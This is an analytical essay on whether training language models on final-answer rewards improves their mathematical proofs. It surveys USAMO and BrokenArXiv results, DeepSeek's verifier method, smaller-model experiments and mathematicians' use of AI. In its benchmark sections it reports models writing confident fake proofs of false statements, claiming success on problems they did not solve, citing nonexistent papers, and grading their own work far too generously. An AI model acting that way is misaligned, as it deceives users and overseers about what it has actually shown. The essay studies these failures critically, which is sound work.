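Failed attempts waste little time only if someone can recognize them quickly. A program can often test a thousand proposed counterexamples overnight. But if a model writes a thousand proofs in prose and only one is correct, a mathematician who needs an hour to read each proof could spend most of a year finding the correct one. The new opportunities are therefore greatest where there is a witness to test or a formal proof to check. Premise 1 still matters, but the relevant share includes witnesses and formal proofs as well as final answers.

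### What would refute the premise about training

Premise 2 is about what answer training changes, so one model's abilities at one moment can't settle it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 post by a former olympiad medallist, compares two abilities of OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI had reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could run programs. But on problems from a Hungarian school competition, many of which require proofs, the medallist found it only about as good as the country's best eighth-grader.

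The post also gives a reason to believe premise 2. The author says the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to somebody who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly in 12 minutes. Problems with numerical answers could in theory require as much creativity as proofs, but the author found problems like that surprisingly hard to write. If most of the available problems are exercises in calculation, rewarding correct answers may mainly teach calculation.

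But a model can be worse at proofs than at final answers and still improve at both. The same author rated an earlier model, o1-preview, at seventh-grade level, one grade below o1 and o3-mini. That is one person's impression, and it doesn't show whether answer training caused the improvement.

In July 2025 Litt listed "unclear rewards" and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to AI systems doing good research on their own, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He added that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear. He has since said that the technology is very likely "bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gowers wonders whether a model would solve different kinds of problems if its training also penalized it for exploring too many dead ends or taking answers from the literature. Both think that rewards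 affect what a model learns to do. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that the benefit of a reward stays mostly within the kind of task that earned it.

A direct test would compare copies of the same model:

1. Choose a model that has had no answer training, and measure how well it does on final-answer problems and on proof problems.
2. Train one copy only on final-answer problems, with no rewards for proofs and no new proofs to read.
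3. Train a second copy for equally long on the same problems, but hand out the rewards at random. This shows how much a model improves just from practice or from learning the expected format.
4. Give both copies new problems of each kind, and have experts grade the proofs without knowing which copy wrote them.

Suppose the original model scores 30% on both final-answer problems and proofs, and answer training raises its final-answer score to 60%. If its proof score rises to 55% and the second copy hardly improves, premise 2 is false, at least for proofs. If its proof score rises only to 33%, the premise looks right. Judging results in between would require deciding what "mainly" means.

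A commercial model that proves a famous theorem wouldn't refute premise 2, because its developer may have rewarded proofs as well as final answers. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because it didn't test proofs. They trained a small model, GPT-4o mini, on 500 of their final-answer questions and found no improvement on the other 133.

Some of the proof problems should ask for proofs of general statements about groups or topological spaces, with no number to find. If the answer-trained copy improved only on proofs that depend on a calculation, such as finding the 3/2 in the bound on x² + y², a narrower form of premise 2 would still hold.

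## Whether training on final answers teaches proof

In spring 2025 there was good evidence that training on final answers improves a model mainly on questions that have them. Models that matched top human competitors in contests with numerical answers got almost no marks in a contest that required proofs. A year later, the best models did very well in both kinds of contest. Outsiders can't tell how much of those models' improvement in proofs came from training on final answers. Experiments on smaller models suggest that such training can help a lot with proofs, at least once a model has seen plenty of written proofs.

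### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). (The Lean forum discussion mentioned earlier has the same title.) They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, so the solutions could not have been in their training data. Each model wrote four full solutions to each problem. The four graders had all been on a national olympiad team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution from 0 to 7, using marking schemes the team had written. The graders didn't know which model had written a solution, except for five models that the team added later.

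Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42, which is less than 5%. Only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks, Grok 3's on the first problem. The other four models (o4-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1) averaged between 8.0 and 12.6 points, mostly from the two easiest problems. Petrov and colleagues say Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, was available before the problems came out. But *Beyond Benchmarks*, which has some of the same authors, says the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%.

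Problem 5 shows that a right answer can be much easier to find than a proof. It asks for all positive integers k such that, for every n, the average of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients in row n of Pascal's triangle is a whole number. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so 2 + 2ᵏ must be divisible by 3, which rules out every odd k. Checking a few more rows suggests that every even k works, which is correct. A solver could submit "all even k" within minutes, but the hard part is proving that all of them work. No model averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points. QwQ correctly worked out that the even numbers satisfy the condition, but then gave only the number 2 as its boxed final answer.

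Many models boxed an answer even when the problem didn't ask for one. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training on final answers, which needs a clearly marked answer to reward. The models also tended to assume that a pattern in small cases always holds, which often works when only the answer counts, and they almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Training on final answers is a plausible explanation for all three habits, but the study tested existing models and didn't vary their training.

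The gap between scores on numerical contests and the USAMO also reflects difficulty. Students qualify for the USAMO through easier contests such as the AIME, so a model could do worse on it even if writing proofs were no harder for it than finding answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) avoids this problem by checking proofs and final answers on the same questions. It contains more than 5,000 proofs by language models, which people marked as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy when its proof had to be correct too, while o3 lost almost 30% because it reached right answers by bad arguments much more often. Both models still usually had a valid argument behind a right answer, so the difficulty of the USAMO probably explains a good part of their low scores there.

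### Scores a year later

GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. OpenAI published its documentation for the model in April 2026, a month after the contest, so the training data could have included solutions. The older GPT-5.4 scored 95%. The table compares these proof scores with each model's average on contests that require only a final answer. The last column is for BrokenArXiv, the collection of false statements.

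| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 9.2% |

Models that are better at final answers also tend to be better at proofs, with a correlation of about 0.84 across these seven models. But there are big exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 trails GPT-5.4 by only 4 points on final answers but by 48 points on the USAMO, a gap equal to almost three of the six problems. MathArena warns that its proof contests are too small to rank models reliably, but this gap is probably too large to be chance. Skill at finding final answers can't explain most of it. The two developers may have rewarded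 proofs to different degrees, or one model may write out its arguments more carefully.

GPT-5.5 scored higher on proofs than on final answers, but that doesn't mean proofs are easier for it. Its final-answer average includes Apex, a set of 12 problems that MathArena chose because every model it tried in August 2025 had failed them. GPT-5.5 scored 80% on Apex and 97% on the AIME.

Scores on much harder final-answer questions rose just as quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (September 2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Some of the increase may come from the corrections, because a correct answer doesn't match a stored answer that is wrong. Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős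 with one attempt at each, but no person had solved any of them before, so the low score isn't evidence that it is worse at proofs than at final answers.

The best scores on the USAMO and on Tier 4 both rose from about 5% to about 98% in little more than a year. This could have happened because training on final answers teaches proof, because developers began to reward proofs during the same period, or because they trained better models in general.

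### Proofs of false statements

On each of BrokenArXiv's 87 statements, a model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't find a proof. A language model judges the responses, but it only has to decide whether a response claims to prove the statement. MathArena's team checked the judge's decisions by hand and found them almost perfectly accurate.

GPT-5.4 produced supposed proofs of 62% of the false statements, although it scored 95% on the USAMO. Claude Opus 4.6 produced them for more than 95%. Every USAMO problem can be solved, so always reporting success does not lower a model's score there.

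Training on final answers may encourage this habit. A wrong answer and an admission of failure both score zero, so a model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 by answering and zero by declining. But rewards for proofs could have the same effect if the grader is too generous. Gonzalez and colleagues found that model judges marked solvers down for correcting a false premise and rewarded made-up proofs of impossible theorems. We therefore can't tell from the BrokenArXiv scores which kind of reward is responsible.

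### What developers disclose

A developer that wants to reward proofs needs a reliable grader, and few language models were good enough in early 2025. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the USAMO solutions using a marking scheme and a correct solution. It gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9. Training a model on such grades would have taught it very little about proof.

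Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek therefore trained a grader of their own in 2025, which they call a verifier. They argued that answer training leaves models with two weaknesses: they often write invalid proofs, and they can't recognize an invalid proof when they see one. DeepSeek's method has three main parts:

1. **Training the verifier.** Mathematicians scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier then learned to predict these scores, with a reward that fell as its prediction moved further from the experts' score.
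2. **Checking the criticism.** A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 but invent the faults it listed. A second grader therefore checks whether the faults are real and justify the score. This raised the average quality of the verifier's criticism from 0.85 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1, without making its scores less accurate.
3. **Training the prover.** The model writes a proof and then grades it. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the model's own assessment makes up the other 24%.

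If the model writes a worthless proof and claims that it is complete, the reward is 0. If the model instead gives the proof a 0 and correctly describes what is wrong, the reward is 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. This scheme rewards the model for admitting failure, which training on final answers doesn't do, but rewards it much more for finding a proof.

The resulting model, DeepSeekMath-V2, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

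DeepSeekMath-V2 also did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems without any revision. That comparison is weaker evidence because the grader was DeepSeek's own verifier, which the model had learned to satisfy. Neither result shows that training on final answers couldn't have produced the same improvement. To show that, DeepSeek would have needed to compare the model with a copy trained for equally long on final answers.

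Other developers have since copied the method. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training the model Nemotron-3-Ultra on 9,597 proof problems, with rewards that largely follow DeepSeek's. The developers used only problems that the model had solved in one, two or three out of four attempts, so that it had both successful and failed attempts to learn from. Proof scores, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose quickly during training.

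Much less is public about how the most capable models were trained. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) calls the training of the proprietary systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO "largely undisclosed". We don't know whether OpenAI rewarded proofs when it trained GPT-5.5, or whether Anthropic did when it trained Claude Opus 4.6, so we can't tell whether answer training or something else explains GPT-5.5's 98% on the USAMO or Claude Opus 4.6's 47%.

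### Experiments with smaller models

Nobody seems to have published the test described in the previous section, which would train copies of one model with real and random answer rewards and compare their proofs. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, come closest. They trained a medium-sized model called SU-01 in three stages and tested it after each one:

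1. **Imitation.** The model learned to reproduce about 338,000 solutions, criticisms and corrections, most of them written by a stronger model. They covered science and programming as well as mathematics, and the aim was to teach rigorous arguments and self-checking.
2. **Answer training.** The model practised on 8,967 mathematics and physics problems with final answers.
3. **Proof training.** DeepSeekMath-V2 read each full solution and gave it a 1 or a 0. The model also practised correcting its own failed proofs.

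The proof test has 30 easier and 30 harder olympiad problems, and a separate test requires only final answers.

| Stage completed | Final answers | Easier proofs | Harder proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Answer training | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Proof training | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |

The average proof score across all 60 problems rose from 20% to 57.6%. About 16 points came during imitation, 15 during answer training and 7 during proof training. Answer training did not reward the quality of arguments, yet proofs improved almost as much as final answers during that stage. This is the best evidence against the premise that answer training helps mainly with final answers.

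Imitation had temporarily reduced the model's final-answer score by 9 points, so part of the next stage's gain may have been just the model recovering lost ability. Without a copy trained on random rewards, we also can't tell how much the model gained just from more practice. Proof training came last, when the model may have had little room left to improve on the easier problems, so the 7 points probably underestimate what proof training could do by itself.

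The starting model is evidence for the other side, since it was already good at final answers but scored only 6.2% on the harder proofs. Li and colleagues think answer training strengthened the rigorous habits the model had learned by imitation. If so, answer training can improve proofs, but how much depends on how the model reasons beforehand.

An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose four of a model's eight attempts at a problem reach the right answer. Answer training reinforces all four, whether or not their arguments are sound. If three are sound, it mostly reinforces good arguments, but if only one is, it mostly reinforces flawed arguments that happened to reach the right answer. Imitating proofs could move a model from the second case to the first.

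Studies of smaller tasks have found both outcomes. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) applied answer training to a model with 7 billion parameters, using problems about scheduling activities and about finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. In the list 2, 9, 4, 1, 7, the longest is 2, 4, 7, so the answer is 3. The reward depended only on the final answer, but the researchers also checked whether the model could identify the right activities or numbers. It got better at identifying the activities. On the subsequence problems, it soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short answers. These answers became more reliable, but the model was worse than the original at finding the subsequence itself.

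*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions that involve images. Answer training increased the number of right answers, but not the number that the model's reasoning supported. That share was 47.4%, compared with 54.7% for a method that also ranked the reasoning behind right answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies problems that a model sometimes answers correctly but doesn't learn to solve through answer training. The model's reasoning on these problems was often poor even when its answer was right, and training didn't improve it. None of these three experiments graded proofs of theorems, so they show how answer training can go wrong, but not how often it does in proof writing.

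Training on proofs can also help a model find final answers. QED-Nano is a small model that Qu and colleagues trained on olympiad proofs but not on questions marked only by their final answers. They first had it imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then rewarded it according to a detailed marking scheme for each problem. The table gives its scores on the olympiad proofs that Li and colleagues used, a second set of proofs, and final answers.

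| Stage | Olympiad proofs | Second proof set | Final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After proof rewards | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Imitation nearly doubled the olympiad proof score but hardly changed the final-answer score. The original model may therefore have been able to do much of the necessary mathematics but not to write a proper proof. This would fit with what the evaluator on Qu's team often found in the model's work, which was circular arguments and unjustified simplifications. Rewards for proofs then raised the final-answer score by 10 points. They also helped a lot on the second set but had no measurable effect on the olympiad proofs.

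The skills behind answers and proofs evidently overlap, so the strict form of the premise about training looks wrong. A weaker form may still be right, in which answer training does little for proofs unless the model has already learned to argue carefully. All of this evidence on proofs comes from contest problems, many of which center on an answer or a calculation. Nobody has shown that answer training helps a model prove general statements about groups or topological spaces.

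### Learning from attempts that are mostly wrong

In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried training models on research problems without reference answers. They collected 14,056 problems, most of them still open, from 1,233 papers, web pages and lists. Two language models then made about 220,000 attempts to solve them. Two stronger models judged a sample of 1,000 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 3.7% as correct, and Claude Fable 5.1 marked 4.3%.

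Son and colleagues couldn't reliably select the correct attempts, so they selected those that showed effort. In a trial, 22% of the responses didn't attempt the problem, for example because the model declared it open, and 38% cited papers that appeared not to exist. Telling the model to make a real attempt and identify any unresolved steps reduced these figures to 0% and 7%. A keyword filter then removed more of the bad responses. A model that the team had trained on unfiltered attempts produced repetitive and invented text.

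They used the filtered attempts to train three small models by imitation. For the main comparison, one version of each model learned from about 50,000 conventional examples and 77,000 research attempts. Another version learned from 100,000 conventional examples, which contained about the same amount of text. The conventional examples came from an existing dataset whose mathematics questions are mostly contest problems. The mixture gave better results on every kind of test, with the largest gain on proofs:

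- **Olympiad questions with final answers:** 2.0 points
- **Graduate and research questions with short answers:** 0.8 points
- **Research questions with numbers or formulas as answers:** 2.6 points
- **Proofs from QEDBench:** 5.7 points

This experiment shows that proof scores can improve without proof rewards or a collection of checked proofs. It doesn't test answer training, because the models received no rewards and most of the research problems had no known answer. Son and colleagues suggest that even failed attempts expose a model to advanced concepts and a wider variety of approaches. That could be right, but much of the improvement may also have come from the correct attempts. If 4% of the 77,000 attempts were correct, the training data included about 3,000 correct solutions to research problems, and QED-Nano improved greatly after imitating 7,500 proofs.

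The proof gain is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the proofs, and it was the most generous of the three judges MathArena used for the USAMO. Gonzalez and colleagues found that model judges tend not to give a zero to coherent mathematics, even when it is irrelevant to the problem. A model that had imitated thousands of serious but failed attempts might write the kind of proof that such a judge overrates. The gain is less than 0.06 on QEDBench's scale from 0 to 1, so it could arise just from Gemini grading the new style slightly more generously.

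The results for each dataset give some support to the idea that models improve most on material like their training data. Training on the conventional examples alone raised the three models' scores by an average of 9.5 points on olympiad questions and zero on graduate and research questions. Training on the research attempts alone raised them by 6.9 points on olympiad questions and 2.1 on graduate and research questions. One model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 54% to 65% on AIME problems after training on the conventional examples, but fell from 13% to 10% on research questions from recent papers. All of these tests used final answers, so the gains differed because of the kind of mathematics, not because some tests required a proof.

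## What working mathematicians get from the models

Mathematicians' experience with the models can test the argument's conclusion that they are of little use, regardless of how much of the models' ability came from answer training. Abrishami (2026) reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

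### Acknowledgements in preprints

The share of papers that acknowledge AI can rise because more authors use it or because more of its users disclose it, and both probably happened between April and August. A few weeks after OpenAI announced its unit distance result in May, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. Hundreds signed it and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* (2026).

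In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) manually checked for a statement about AI in each of the 152 papers that appeared in arXiv's classical analysis and representation theory categories between 14 and 18 September.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
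| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

The share of papers with mathematical use of AI could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the papers without a statement about AI use involved it, to 91%, if all of them did. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low. Among the 67 papers with a statement, 79% report mathematical use, but that is a poor guide to the rest, because authors who didn't use AI have less reason to mention it.

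In De Bie's sample, 40% of papers acknowledge some use of AI, compared with 25% in Abrishami's for August. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. De Bie looked a month later, at two fields instead of all of mathematics, and in the week after news that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

Classical analysis and representation theory had almost the same number of papers reporting mathematical use of models, 28 and 25. Representation theory supplied only 1.4% of the field labels behind Zhang and colleagues' final-answer questions. It is a smaller field than some, so that share doesn't show how often its results have final answers, but there is no sign here that mathematicians use models mainly in fields with many final answers.

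Disclosure of AI use is likely to keep rising whether or not use does. De Bie emailed every paper's authors to ask for a statement, and several promised to add one. He also reports that the publisher Springer will require statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Such rules don't guarantee useful data. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes the rule at SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, as too vague to be effective. Authors who broke it were rarely penalized, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to be helpful. De Bie also points out that "proofreading" can mean correcting the English or checking the proofs.

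The share of papers that involve AI can also differ from the share of mathematicians who use it. If heavy users of AI post more papers than other people, they make up a larger share of the papers than of the profession. ArXiv received a record 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, almost double the figure for September 2024, according to The Insider (2026). Since 1 October it has limited each author to two submissions a month, because AI tools have removed the practical limit on how much one person can write. A paper whose authors used a model for one afternoon also counts the same as one that a model mostly wrote.

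### Searches, programs and calculations

Aaron Pixton, an algebraic geometer at the University of Michigan, writes in *Large Language Models in Math* (2026) that he uses models fairly often but doubts that they speed up his research by more than about 15%. By the formula for the overall speed-up, a 15% gain means that models affect about 13% of his working time if they make that part instantaneous, or 14.5% if they make it ten times as fast. Both figures are well above the 3% that would make the argument work and well below 30%. The 15% estimate is one person's impression, and Pixton expects other people's experience to differ greatly.

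Much of the benefit comes from tasks that produce no mathematics by themselves, such as finding papers. In August 2025, Pixton suspected that every finite connected graph has a natural space of polynomials whose dimension is the number of spanning trees in the graph. A spanning tree is a set of edges that joins all the vertices without forming a loop. A triangle has three, one for each edge left out. He didn't know what such a space would be called, so a keyword search was unlikely to find it. A model that could search by meaning returned several papers, and one of them had what he wanted.

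In October 2025, OpenAI staff wrongly presented solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 had found in the existing literature as new, but the searches were still useful. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Terence Tao then saw such time-saving work as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

Pixton also has models write programs to work out examples that are too messy to do by hand. He checks the results as he would check those of his own code. The models make programming and literature searches much faster, but he spent little time on either before, so he saves only a bit of time overall.

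In some projects, calculation is most of the work. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a computation in the Monster group, the largest of the 26 sporadic groups, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. A team with considerable resources had been working on it when someone outside the team finished it in 43 hours on a supercomputing cluster. He used a method generated by ChatGPT, a much more intricate version of an existing algorithm, and later invited the team to write a joint paper with him. A member of the team estimates that they would have needed months to develop the method. Reports of a 15% speed-up and of several months saved can both be accurate, since they come from people with very different problems.

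### Lemmas and other small questions

In 2025, Pixton listed proofs among the things for which he found models unhelpful. One model split a proof into cases for odd and even n, then wrote in the even case that n/2 is odd, which is false for numbers such as 4. He wrote that human proofs usually have only a few places where an error is likely, whereas every line of a model's proof was suspect. The models also seemed to use only standard techniques.

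A year later, Pixton judged that some conversations with models had become a net benefit to his understanding of mathematics, though still a small one. Models work best for him as "sanity checkers". When he reaches a statement he doesn't fully understand, he asks whether it has a simple proof or an obvious counterexample. For instance, he had forgotten the standard proof that any convex polytope (a shape such as a polygon or polyhedron, in any dimension) can be divided into simplices without adding new corners. In the plane, simplices are triangles, so a square can be divided by cutting it along its diagonal.

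To ask a model a question, Pixton has to write it out with all of its special conventions, and a serious reply from a leading model can take up to three hours. He doesn't mind much, because writing the question out often answers it and he can ask just before a break. A short reply takes little time to read. If the reply is instead a claim that the statement is true for deep reasons, he has to check the model's work, which may not be worth it.

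He once asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested. The proof had four main steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair these lemmas before replacing them with his own argument. In hindsight, he should have kept the observation and ignored the rest. The model contributed to the final proof, but it's unclear whether it saved time.

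Many of Pixton's problems are of the form "come up with a good formula for X", and he finds that models have more trouble with these than with requests to prove or disprove a statement. This also complicates the idea that models trained on answers should be best at finding answers. Such a problem has no unique reference answer, because many formulas can be correct and the difficulty is in finding a good one. The nth Fibonacci number, for example, equals a sum of binomial coefficients and also a combination of nth powers of two irrational numbers. The first formula suggests a way of counting something, and the second gives the rate of growth. A checker that tests whether an answer equals one of these formulas would accept the other, but it would also accept many correct formulas that give no insight.

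### OpenAI's results from May to October

The results that made headlines are mostly complete solutions to open problems. The first major one, in May 2026, was the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about pairs of points in the plane that are exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid of n points with spacing 1, nearly every point has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. Reducing the spacing to 1/5 raises this to about 6n pairs, because nearly every point then has 12 others at distance 1 (5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4²).

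Finer grids can produce more pairs than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no pattern does much better, meaning for every δ > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that OpenAI's model used advanced number theory to find less symmetric patterns with far more pairs.

The conjecture is about what happens as n grows, so no single pattern of points could refute it. Although people call this refutation a counterexample, it needs a proof about infinitely many patterns, so a program can't test it the way it can test the map that refuted the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians have still accepted it. Three of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August, with Lean proofs, also concern Erdős's problems. Any remaining doubts about the ten are mainly about the formal statements,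 as in the argument over Connes's rigidity conjecture.

The collection OpenAI published on 6 October is far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the new internal model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

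OpenAI disclosed that the model attempted 4,000 problems, a figure companies rarely give. If each group of results comes from one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of them. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each group took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, counting those failures, rather than three. Both figures are rough, since a problem could lead to several groups, and partial progress counts as a result. We also can't tell how hard the problems were. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

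OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, a mathematician with access to the model might get similar results with little effort. But the company hasn't released the model or the prompts, and Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat the claim as unverified until others can reproduce it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions work on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture as exceptions to the standard procedure, and adds that people edited the zeta paper for readability.

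### How much of the October collection people have checked

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives the number as 300. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

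OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

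These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, and that is a minimum, because few people could have read many of the others in a day. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the majority, which have no Lean proof. Correct proofs may also be less new than they look. Tom's Hardware reports that some researchers who examined the papers found results that other people had already published.

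AGMAI, the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted before the release, has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, although Engadget said the group had confirmed them. A week before the release, AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the research community can't use, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians.

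Even when a result has a Lean proof, readers may still need to check that the accompanying paper gives the same argument. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September with a paper and a Lean proof. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't correspond, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case the result would stand, but the paper would not explain the Lean proof.

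On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had also proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. A committee of five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page proof private while they checked it. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist who writes a blog at Columbia University, disputes OpenAI's claim that the result is part of the million-dollar prize problem. He doesn't claim to have found a mistake in the proof, but the official description of the problem excludes existence proofs by compactness alone. Such a proof shows that a sequence of approximations has a convergent subsequence, without establishing that the limit has the properties it should.

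Woit is a fierce critic of the company, but readers can compare the official wording with the theorem. His *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that the committee released the whole manuscript in November. Its assessments of the Yang–Mills part mainly check that the Lean statements match the prose claims, and its assessments of the other parts are highly incomplete.

### Papers that somebody else has to read

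Mathematicians also have extra work when other people use models. SODA 2027 received about 50% more submissions than expected, and Kretschmer had 42 to review. At least 12 were poor papers that relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot. One of the others received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance. One team admitted that they had never read their own submission and planned to use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing model.

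If a mathematician referees more papers because models have made them easier to write, the formula for the speed-up should include the extra hours, even if she never uses a model herself. Nobody can read all these papers in the usual way, but a mathematician who skips some may miss the answer to her own problem.

OpenAI's October papers are hard to read even for specialists. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI garbage", according to Infobae, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who looked at others, thought they cited earlier work better than before. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the solution and gave up.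 Even if the proof is right, he was no closer to understanding why the theorem is true.

The releases have also changed how some people work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three researchers hurried to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. According to Tom's Hardware, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that the October release wiped out the whole research programme of some early-career mathematicians, and that some now fear they contributed to this by using AI tools on their unpublished work. Buckmaster has a personal stake, because he and Levent Alpöge accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its Navier–Stokes solution, an accusation the company denies.

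A result that ends somebody's project may still be good for mathematics. But if mathematicians stop discussing unfinished ideas in public, everybody else loses access to those ideas, and a count of solved problems won't include that loss.

### Examples and general theorems

In August 2026 Gowers observed that the most famous results by language models were mostly examples or counterexamples. The results on the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and Connes's rigidity conjecture fit his description. So does one of Pixton's favourites, a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which is a consistent way to describe the sphere with complex coordinates.

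Gowers's tentative explanation is that models succeed largely by trying many ideas quickly, which would suit them well to searching for an object. He also cautioned that models had proved hard theorems, so the pattern doesn't show a limit on what they can do.

Part of the pattern may come from which results become famous. A counterexample to a well-known conjecture is surprising and often quick to check, while a 60-page proof of something experts already believed gets less attention. So even a model equally good at proofs and counterexamples might become known mainly for its counterexamples.

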